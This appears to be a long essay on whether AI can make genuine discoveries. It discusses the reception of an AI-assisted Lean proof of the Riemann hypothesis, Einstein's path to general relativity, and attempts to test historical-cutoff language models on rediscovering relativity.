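On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded lecture theatre at Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). By then several people had started writing out the argument for human readers.

The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's 265-page guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements rather than proving. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that needs only an average of a prime sum at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, ...). She too leaves out the proof of the main arithmetic bound. Both accounts stop roughly where Naskręcki locates the difficulty. The first step of the argument is still long, though the last two are becoming short and clear.

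Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also takes on the first step. He follows Sernau's shorter arrangement, relies only on published results and never refers to the Lean code. His account runs to more than 550 pages. It uses the theta lifts to get an upper bound on a certain volume, and analyzes the same objects with the tools of modern number theory to get a lower bound on a determinant. The prime sum has to fit between these two bounds. Human readers will need months to check the proof, but a mistake in it would no longer cast doubt on the theorem.

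The first section's test for understanding a proof requires someone to name its crucial assumption. A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 helps apply this test to the Riemann hypothesis. It has the same kind of mirror symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line. Unlike the zeta function, it can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime. An explanation of the Riemann hypothesis should therefore show where the proof uses the primes, because an argument from symmetry alone would also apply to Davenport and Heilbronn's function, for which the conclusion is false.

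The outline above partly passes this test. It shows how the primes come in, through the weighted sum, and why a ceiling on that sum rules out zeros to the right of the line. Its reason for the ceiling, that "a chain of a million theta lifts imitates a repeated zero", is a start, and an expert can get more out of it than a beginner. But a mathematician could not yet rebuild the proof from it, so it does not meet the standard Kevin Buzzard set for understanding the Jacobian counterexample. Most of the explanation for the Jacobian map took two days, whereas in late November Buzzard said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

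### Deep Blue and the map of fields

The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the proof looks like brute force. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching much further ahead than any person could. Zador argues in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematics is similar. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the hard part is finding it. An AI trained on the literature of every field can search more widely than a specialist.

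The picture of the tree is correct, but it applies equally to Euclid's proofs, so it doesn't show whether anyone found a given proof by brute force. Claude's search was also far smaller than Deep Blue's. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. If each of Claude's 650 failed ideas in August counted as one position, Deep Blue would have needed three millionths of a second for all of them. No machine could search a tree of proofs as Deep Blue searched chess, because even ten options at each of 1,000 steps would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰ paths. Claude's search was feasible because it had learned which ideas were worth trying.

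Yates calls the proof a possible "Move 37" for mathematics, after a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake. He is talking about the significance of the event, but AlphaGo's method is also a closer match than Deep Blue's. AlphaGo used networks trained on earlier games to decide which moves to explore, whereas Deep Blue relied far more on the number of positions it searched. Neither program had anyone like Alpöge, who told the machine where to search.

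Zador's second claim, that the proof draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics, is easier to test. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each file in five Lean proofs to one of those fields. Two of the proofs were found with AI and three by people. His first measure is the effective number of fields, which equals *N* if a proof's steps are spread evenly over *N* fields and is lower if they are spread unevenly. A standard formula with this property is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so a proof with half its steps in one field and a quarter in each of two others would score about 2.7. His second measure is the share of links between steps that join two different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 effective fields and 29 percent of links joining different fields.

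This fits the second half of Tao's remark from March, about a new connection between areas. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But his measurements are weak evidence. He says that he is not a mathematician, that the analysis was automatic, and that he sorted the files more roughly for two of the five proofs. Sorting files into fields is also unreliable in general. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a separate map of the same 175,187 files, uses a classifier that matches a language model's classification of a file only about half the time.

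Such errors would make a proof look more varied than it is. If every file belonged to the same field, and a classifier labelled half of them correctly and scattered the rest, only about a quarter of the links between files would join two correctly labelled files. Nearly all the others would seem to cross fields. Links within a file can't be affected, because the whole file gets one label. The original proof's files are very short, averaging about 100 lines, so it probably has an unusually large share of links between files. Repeating the measurement on Sernau's version would be useful. If the figures changed a lot, they would depend more on how Claude arranged the code than on what the proof needs.

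The result would provide little evidence about search, because a proof can draw on twelve fields whether a machine tried everything or somebody saw what the fields had in common.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

Philosophers argued over the four-colour theorem because its proof relied on a computer to check the cases. The Riemann proof has revived that argument in a stronger form, since at first nobody understood even its plan in any detail. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that a proof must be something mathematicians can share and understand. People take most of what they know on trust, they argue, but someone who doubts a theorem can in principle go through the proof and check it themselves. They can do this only if they can follow it. On this view, anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis in late November because Lean had accepted the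 proof was relying on a program's testimony.

De Toffoli and Duede also describe a difficulty for their own position. Ordinary proofs have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation of why they still establish their conclusions is that somebody could, in principle, turn them into complete formal proofs. If so, it would be strange to accept an ordinary proof as a proof but not the complete formal proof that Alpöge and Claude produced.

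In practice, mathematicians have long relied on testimony too. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who has written a history of how they accept proofs, mentions the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee ever read all of it. Fukui argues that once people have agreed on a formal statement, a checker can decide whether a proof establishes it, so that step no longer needs peer review. Human judgement is still needed before the proof, to get the statement right, and after it, to find out why the theorem is true. When a referee doubted Fukui's own proof about magic squares of square numbers and suggested that he write it in Lean, the attempt exposed a step he had never proved.

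A rival attempt shows that a proof written in ordinary mathematics can also fail. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Masullo had been working on a proof without AI. Masullo's manuscript had 940 pages of ordinary mathematics, the kind of text De Toffoli and Duede think a proof should be. According to McBurnett, about ninety people with coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

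De Toffoli and Duede want one word to cover two things that seem best kept separate. The Lean check on 21 November settled whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and there is no good reason to wait for Liu's readers before accepting the answer. Yates points out that hundreds of published results begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Mathematicians can now drop that condition. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, but it was certain to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis held. The test is now certain to be correct, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis holds.

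De Toffoli and Duede are largely right about the first days if the question is whether mathematicians have gained what they hoped for from a proof. Mathematicians valued this problem partly for the ideas they expected a proof to contain, and they get none of those ideas from a certificate. This is compatible with Duede and Friedman's view, mentioned in the first section, that a discovery does not require understanding. Someone can discover that a theorem is true before anyone has what De Toffoli and Duede would call a proof.

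Their position faces a newer problem. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom extended the method within ten days to the zeta functions of whole families of other number systems, though the result so far depends on three published theorems being correct. If machines can apply a proof's ideas elsewhere before people have absorbed it, then a proof can be fruitful without being intelligible to people, though it would still not give them the explanation they wanted.

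### Credit for explaining

Tao had suggested a practical response in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, before the Riemann proof existed. McBurnett quotes the main passages. Tao thought that mathematics was moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance of them, while its journals and prizes were still designed for scarcity, so he proposed giving less credit for being first to prove something and more for digestion, his word for the work he did on the Jacobian counterexample. In the lecture, digestion includes exposition, refereeing, publication and "canonicalization", in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considered canonicalization the most valuable part.

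The Riemann proof is a good argument for the proposal. The first proof was more than 200 times as long as the one that replaced it five days later, and the replacement is surely not the right proof either. Yet Alpöge's name will stay attached to the theorem, while few people outside the field will hear of Sernau, Liu or Holtz. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect this to change by itself. They compare mathematicians to people in a city that uses gold as money. When strangers arrive who can make gold out of anything, there is little point in fighting over it.

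So far, researchers have responded to abundance by hurrying. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that people were using Lean code as a time-stamp to claim theorems before writing them up in a form others could follow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Alpöge's announcement followed the same pattern two months later. A checked file establishes within a day who was first, which makes the old kind of credit easier to award. Tao's kind takes longer, because nobody knows which proof of a theorem is the right one until others have tried to improve on it.

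Explanations may also become easy to produce. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting another account, which runs to 73 pages. Tao calls the record of AI in exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. Lean can't detect that fault, so people would still have to read the explanations to judge which deserve the credit.

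## General relativity: could a machine form a new theory?

In the mathematical cases, somebody had stated the problem before the search began, but in 1907 nobody had stated a problem to which general relativity would be the answer. Albert Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and it replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. People who doubt that search can produce a new theory often cite general relativity, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has turned it into a test for machines. Historians can follow Einstein's route unusually closely because one of his notebooks from the winter of 1912–13 survives.

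### The falling man and the spinning disc

Einstein was working at the patent office in Bern in 1907 when he realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Conversely, if a rocket accelerated a closed lift through empty space at 9.81 metres per second squared, dropped objects would hit the floor as they do on Earth, and nobody inside could tell the difference. Einstein called this the equivalence principle. The principle holds only because all objects fall at the same rate, which Newton had confirmed with his pendulums. In *AI-Newton*, this fact only made one definition of mass redundant, but Einstein took it as a clue to what gravity is.

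The principle leads to predictions without any new data. Suppose a lamp on the lift's floor sends light to the ceiling, a height *h* above. The light takes a time *h*/*c* to get there, where *c* is its speed, and in that time the ceiling gains a speed of *gh*/*c* away from where the light started. This lowers the frequency of the light reaching the ceiling by a fraction *gh*/*c*². By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a building on Earth. For a tower of 22.5 metres the change is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and physicists measured it in 1960.

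This step changed how Einstein represented the problem, much like the restructuring that psychologists study when people solve puzzles. He did not yet have any candidate formulas, so the step is hard to describe as a choice among them.

A second change came in 1912. According to special relativity, measuring rods laid along the rim of a spinning disc shrink, while rods laid along its radius do not. Someone on the disc would therefore find that the rim is more than π times as long as the diameter, so Euclid's geometry does not hold there. If acceleration can have this effect, so can gravity. Einstein asked for help from Marcel Grossmann, a former classmate who was by then a professor of geometry in Zurich. Grossmann found that Bernhard Riemann and later mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces.

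Their main tool was the metric, a set of numbers that convert differences in coordinates into distances. On a globe, one degree of longitude is 111 kilometres at the equator but only 56 at a latitude of 60 degrees. The conversion therefore varies from place to place, and this variation determines the curvature. Space and time together need ten such numbers at every point. Einstein proposed that these ten numbers are the gravitational field, which Newton's theory had described with only one number at each point.

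### What the Zurich notebook shows

Einstein still needed equations for how matter determines the metric, and here his work does look like guided search. He wrote candidates in the notebook and checked each against a few requirements. The equations had to reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak, be consistent with conservation of energy and momentum, and hold in as many coordinate systems as possible, including accelerating ones.

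John Norton, Jürgen Renn, Michel Janssen and other historians have reconstructed these calculations page by page. They found that Einstein came extremely close to the answer almost three years early. On a page marked with Grossmann's name, he wrote down the equations that he would publish on 4 November 1915. Elsewhere he had the final equations of 25 November, in an approximate form for weak fields. He rejected the final equations because they imply that even a weak, steady field curves space, and he was convinced that such a field would affect only the part of the metric that concerns time. His reason for rejecting the 4 November equations is less certain, but several of the historians think he mistook a convenient choice of coordinates for a restriction on the theory itself.

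In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations, which held only in some coordinate systems. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso applied the equations to Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. They got 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept the theory for two more years anyway, and even devised an argument that equations valid in all coordinate systems were impossible.

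Einstein gave up his 1913 field equations in the autumn of 1915, partly because he found that they failed in rotating coordinates. Historians disagree about what he did next. Norton says he went back to the mathematics he had abandoned. Janssen and Renn argue that he kept most of the 1913 framework but changed the definition of the gravitational field, using a different combination of the metric's rates of change to represent it. Einstein called his earlier definition a fateful prejudice, which fits their account well. If they are right, the last stage of the search depended on another small change of representation.

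On 18 November he presented the result for Mercury. For a planet at average distance *a* from a star of mass *M*, on an orbit of eccentricity *e*, the extra turning per orbit, in radians, is

6π*GM*/(*ac*²(1 − *e*²))

For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives a total of 43 arcseconds, with no adjustable parameters. Einstein could do the calculation quickly because he reused the method from 1913. The result did not determine the final equations, though, because his equations of 18 November differed from those of 25 November only where matter is present, and the space around Mercury is practically empty. He added the last term for theoretical reasons.

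| Theory | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law with the exponent 2.0000001573 (1890s) | 42 | no prediction |
| Gunnar Nordström (1913) | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann (1913) | 18 | 0.87 |
| Einstein (November 1915) | 43 | 1.75 |

A program that searched for the best fit to Mercury's orbit would have stopped at Hall and Newcomb's repair (first row), which adjusted one number and introduced no new idea.

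Once the representation and the requirements are right, almost nothing is left to search. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that, in four dimensions, only one kind of equation can be built from the metric and its first and second derivatives and also conserve energy and momentum automatically. That equation is Einstein's, with one optional extra term, the cosmological constant. A computer algebra system could have saved Einstein months of work on the candidates in his notebook. But he rejected the right equation because of a mistaken belief about weak fields, and a system programmed with that belief would have rejected it too.

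### Jogalekar's division

The chemist and science writer Ashutosh Jogalekar argued in 2026 that some famous discoveries, such as Max Planck's radiation formula and the structure of DNA, came largely from fitting models to data, while others, such as Niels Bohr's atom and relativity, did not. This division would help predict what machines can discover, because fitting is what they do best, but the historical record only partly supports it.

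Planck's formula describes how much light of each colour a hot body gives off. In October 1900, Planck learned that new measurements at long wavelengths contradicted the accepted formula. He had been studying how the entropy of an oscillator depends on its energy *U*. One quantity in that work had to be proportional to *U* according to the old formula and to *U*² according to the new data. Planck added the two, *aU* + *bU*², and derived the correct formula from the sum. This was curve fitting, as Jogalekar says, and a program could have done it. But the sum is so simple only because Planck was working with entropy rather than with the brightness that experimenters measured. He introduced the idea that energy comes in separate amounts two months later, when he tried to explain why the formula worked.

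The discovery of DNA's structure fits Jogalekar's first group better. James Watson and Francis Crick built models and compared them with X-ray measurements, many of them by Rosalind Franklin. An earlier model with three strands had failed, and textbooks gave the wrong forms for some of the bases, the four chemical units that carry the genetic information. A colleague, Jerry Donohue, corrected the forms, and Watson then moved cardboard cutouts of the bases around until he found the two pairs that fit. The pairing immediately suggested how DNA copies itself, since each strand determines the other. So a search among models can explain something as well as fit the data.

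Bohr's atom depended on data more than Jogalekar's division suggests. Bohr started from the theoretical problem that an electron circling a nucleus should lose energy and fall in. He made rapid progress in early 1913, after someone pointed him to a formula that the schoolteacher Johann Balmer had fitted to four colours of hydrogen light in 1885. In the formula, each frequency is proportional to 1/4 − 1/*n*², where *n* is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Bohr interpreted the difference between the two terms as a difference between two energies, and concluded that the light came from an electron jumping from one energy to the other. Still, the formula had been available for 28 years without leading anyone else to this idea, which supports where Jogalekar places Bohr.

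Relativity is Djajadikerta's strongest example in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Einstein had hoped since 1907 to explain Mercury's orbit, but he used it to check theories rather than to derive them. For special relativity, Djajadikerta points out that Hendrik Lorentz's theory initially explained the experiments about as well as Einstein's. Lorentz kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and assumed that objects contract as they move through it. A program that judged theories only by how well they fit those experiments could not have chosen between the two.

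Three of the four discoveries therefore combined fitting with a new idea. The division works better for individual steps, such as Planck's October formula and his December explanation, than for whole discoveries.

### The 1911 test

Hassabis proposed his test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* in China's Science and Technology Daily. The test is to train a language model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discusses another version, in which the model's knowledge stops at 1901 and it must arrive at special relativity. The essay concludes that it could not, because it would judge new ideas by the old physics it was trained on and so would not question absolute time.

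The cutoff year for the training data matters a great deal. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published the equivalence principle and a first prediction for the bending of starlight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces was in print, and astronomers knew about Mercury's 43 arcseconds. The training data would include the falling man, so the machine would not have to make the first change of representation itself. It would still have the substantial work of identifying gravity with the metric and finding the equations.

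A reasonable standard for passing the test would be equations that reduce to Newton's law and give 43 arcseconds for Mercury and 1.75 for starlight, with a derivation that physicists can follow. Stating that gravity is the curvature of space should not be enough, because the English mathematician William Clifford had already speculated in the 1870s that matter and its motion might be nothing but curvature. The standard may be too strict in one respect, because a model that came up with Nordström's theory would fail despite having formed a new theory of gravity. Nordström's theory was consistent, simpler than Einstein's and a respectable rival until 1915.

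The number of attempts also matters, because if a model writes a million theories and a physicist who has studied general relativity picks out the right one, the selection relies on modern knowledge. The examiners would have to make the model choose the best of its own theories, using only evidence available in 1911.

The test requires a model trained only on old text, and several groups have started to build such models. Telling a current model to forget the last century would not work. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that language models recall economic figures even when told to respect a historical boundary.

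### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the test. His model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. For a project called Machina Mirabilis, he trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text, mostly from before 1900, and then further on old physics texts. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how he then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to make the model reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. Zhang reports that Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment.

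The model mostly failed, usually by just imitating the style of its sources. Its best answer concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It suggested light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. This is interesting but weak evidence. Old physics books discuss Newton's view that light consists of particles, so the model may have borrowed the idea. Hla also chose the observations knowing which ones would matter, while a physicist in 1900 had to guess.

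GPT-1900 may also have absorbed later knowledge. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a stricter version, says that the standard model's training text "includes some post-1900 data". *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) says that GPT-1900 also learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models wrote.

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, and measured such leaks by asking several models about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. TypewriterLM gave correct information about roughly a fifth of the earlier events and at most 0.6 percent of the later ones. Even with a rate this low, one document containing Einstein's equations would be enough to spoil a relativity test.

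One leak they traced would be especially serious for physics. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes can pass a filter meant to stop at 1913. TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. The same error could let in Einstein's main account of general relativity, which he published in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal that began in the eighteenth century.

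Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe further problems with a larger model trained on text up to the end of 1930. Despite the cutoff, its output included some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Software also has to convert scans of old books into text. Older programs make so many errors that, for the same computing, training on their output gives a model only about 30 percent of the benefit of training on human transcriptions. Modern AI systems read the pages more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question as a reason to build such models, but theirs could not be used to answer it, because its training text includes books from the 1920s that explain general relativity.

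The models are also weak. The table shows the scores Luo and colleagues measured for them on the harder of two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 22 billion tokens, to 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens, to 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 260 billion tokens, to 1930 | 35.6% |
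| Qwen3-4B | modern text | 51.6% |

Some of the gap comes from modern wording and topics, but a model that does no better than guessing on school science had no realistic chance of deriving Einstein's equations. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a stronger model could. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but still far less capable than the models that now prove theorems.

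More text would help only if it covered the relevant physics and mathematics. TypewriterLM's sources are in English, and scientific papers make up 0.13 percent of them. Einstein published in German, and the standard survey of the geometry he needed was in French. A model limited to English books would have to reinvent much of the mathematics that Grossmann found in the library.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because the builders would have to rule out leaks of the theory in hundreds of billions of words of training text and hints in the questions. General relativity is only one theory, chosen because it turned out to be right, so testing many discoveries, each with its own cutoff, would be more informative. Hla has taken a step in this direction with *GPT-1905*, whose training text stops just before special relativity and includes Lorentz's theory of the electron.

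### Can current models form new concepts?

Another approach is to disguise the discovery. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, so that a model is less likely to recall the answer. But whoever writes the puzzle has already decided which facts are relevant, and for general relativity that would be a large part of the work.

One of the best-known negative results is now out of date. For *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Scientific Reports, 2025), Ding and Li tested ChatGPT-4 in April 2024 on a simplified version of work by Jacques Monod and François Jacob, who won a Nobel Prize in 1965 for showing how genes control other genes. ChatGPT-4 had to find out what three genes in a bacterium do, using a simulated laboratory that allowed 120 different experiments. It proposed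 5 hypotheses, designed 12 experiments and scored 1 point out of 4. Ding and Li concluded that it could make only incremental discoveries, and noted that it was confident it had succeeded.

The human results came from an experiment that Takeshi Okada and Herbert Simon ran in the 1990s using the same task. On average, participants proposed 14 hypotheses but scored only 1.67, so most of them didn't make the discovery either. The task also didn't require a new concept, since every hypothesis assigned known functions, such as inhibiting, to genes on a list. The comparison is useful evidence about how narrowly a 2024 model searched, but it can't support the title's claim about human creativity.

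Current models are much better at existing physics. In a 2026 study led from Yale, physicists reviewed 250 answers that standard tests had marked as wrong and found that the models had made only 12 real physics errors. After the physicists corrected the tests, scores that had been as low as 30 percent rose as high as 94 percent, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). But the models were still answering questions that somebody else had written.

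Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a modern language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with the assumptions themselves. There was too little data to infer them by generalising, and they could not be deduced because they were the premises. Forming them required *abduction*, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain something. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of abduction and thinks they need simulated physical experience, similar to the feeling of falling that Einstein drew on.

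Zahavy is right that the data did not force the theory on anyone, but the conclusion about language models doesn't follow. Einstein's thought experiment can be written down in a few sentences, and the argument doesn't show that a system must feel a fall to reason about one. Grossmann knew that the right mathematics already existed in another field, and language models are especially good at supplying that kind of knowledge. In the Riemann proof, Claude also proposed a chain of theta lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros, which looks like a new hypothesis, though one about how to solve a mathematical problem. In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan similarly called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions, but added that it combined ideas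 already in the literature.

As of 2026, there is less evidence from the natural sciences. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks and principles. They find AI examples of the first two kinds, including protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but put only a question mark for the third. They attribute this partly to researchers' choices, since the most successful recent systems are built for prediction. *AI-Newton* defined mass and energy on its own, but only in simulations, and physicists already had both concepts.

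A few researchers test new hypotheses by checking whether they appear in later papers. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that generated 103 research hypotheses using a model released in December 2025. Of these, 40 appeared in papers published after 2025, which the model could not have read. This avoids most of the problems with testing on old text, and 39 percent is a respectable result. But the method favors ideas that other researchers were about to have anyway. The equivalence principle would have done badly on this test in 1907, because Einstein published almost nothing more on gravity until 1911, and few others took up the idea before then.
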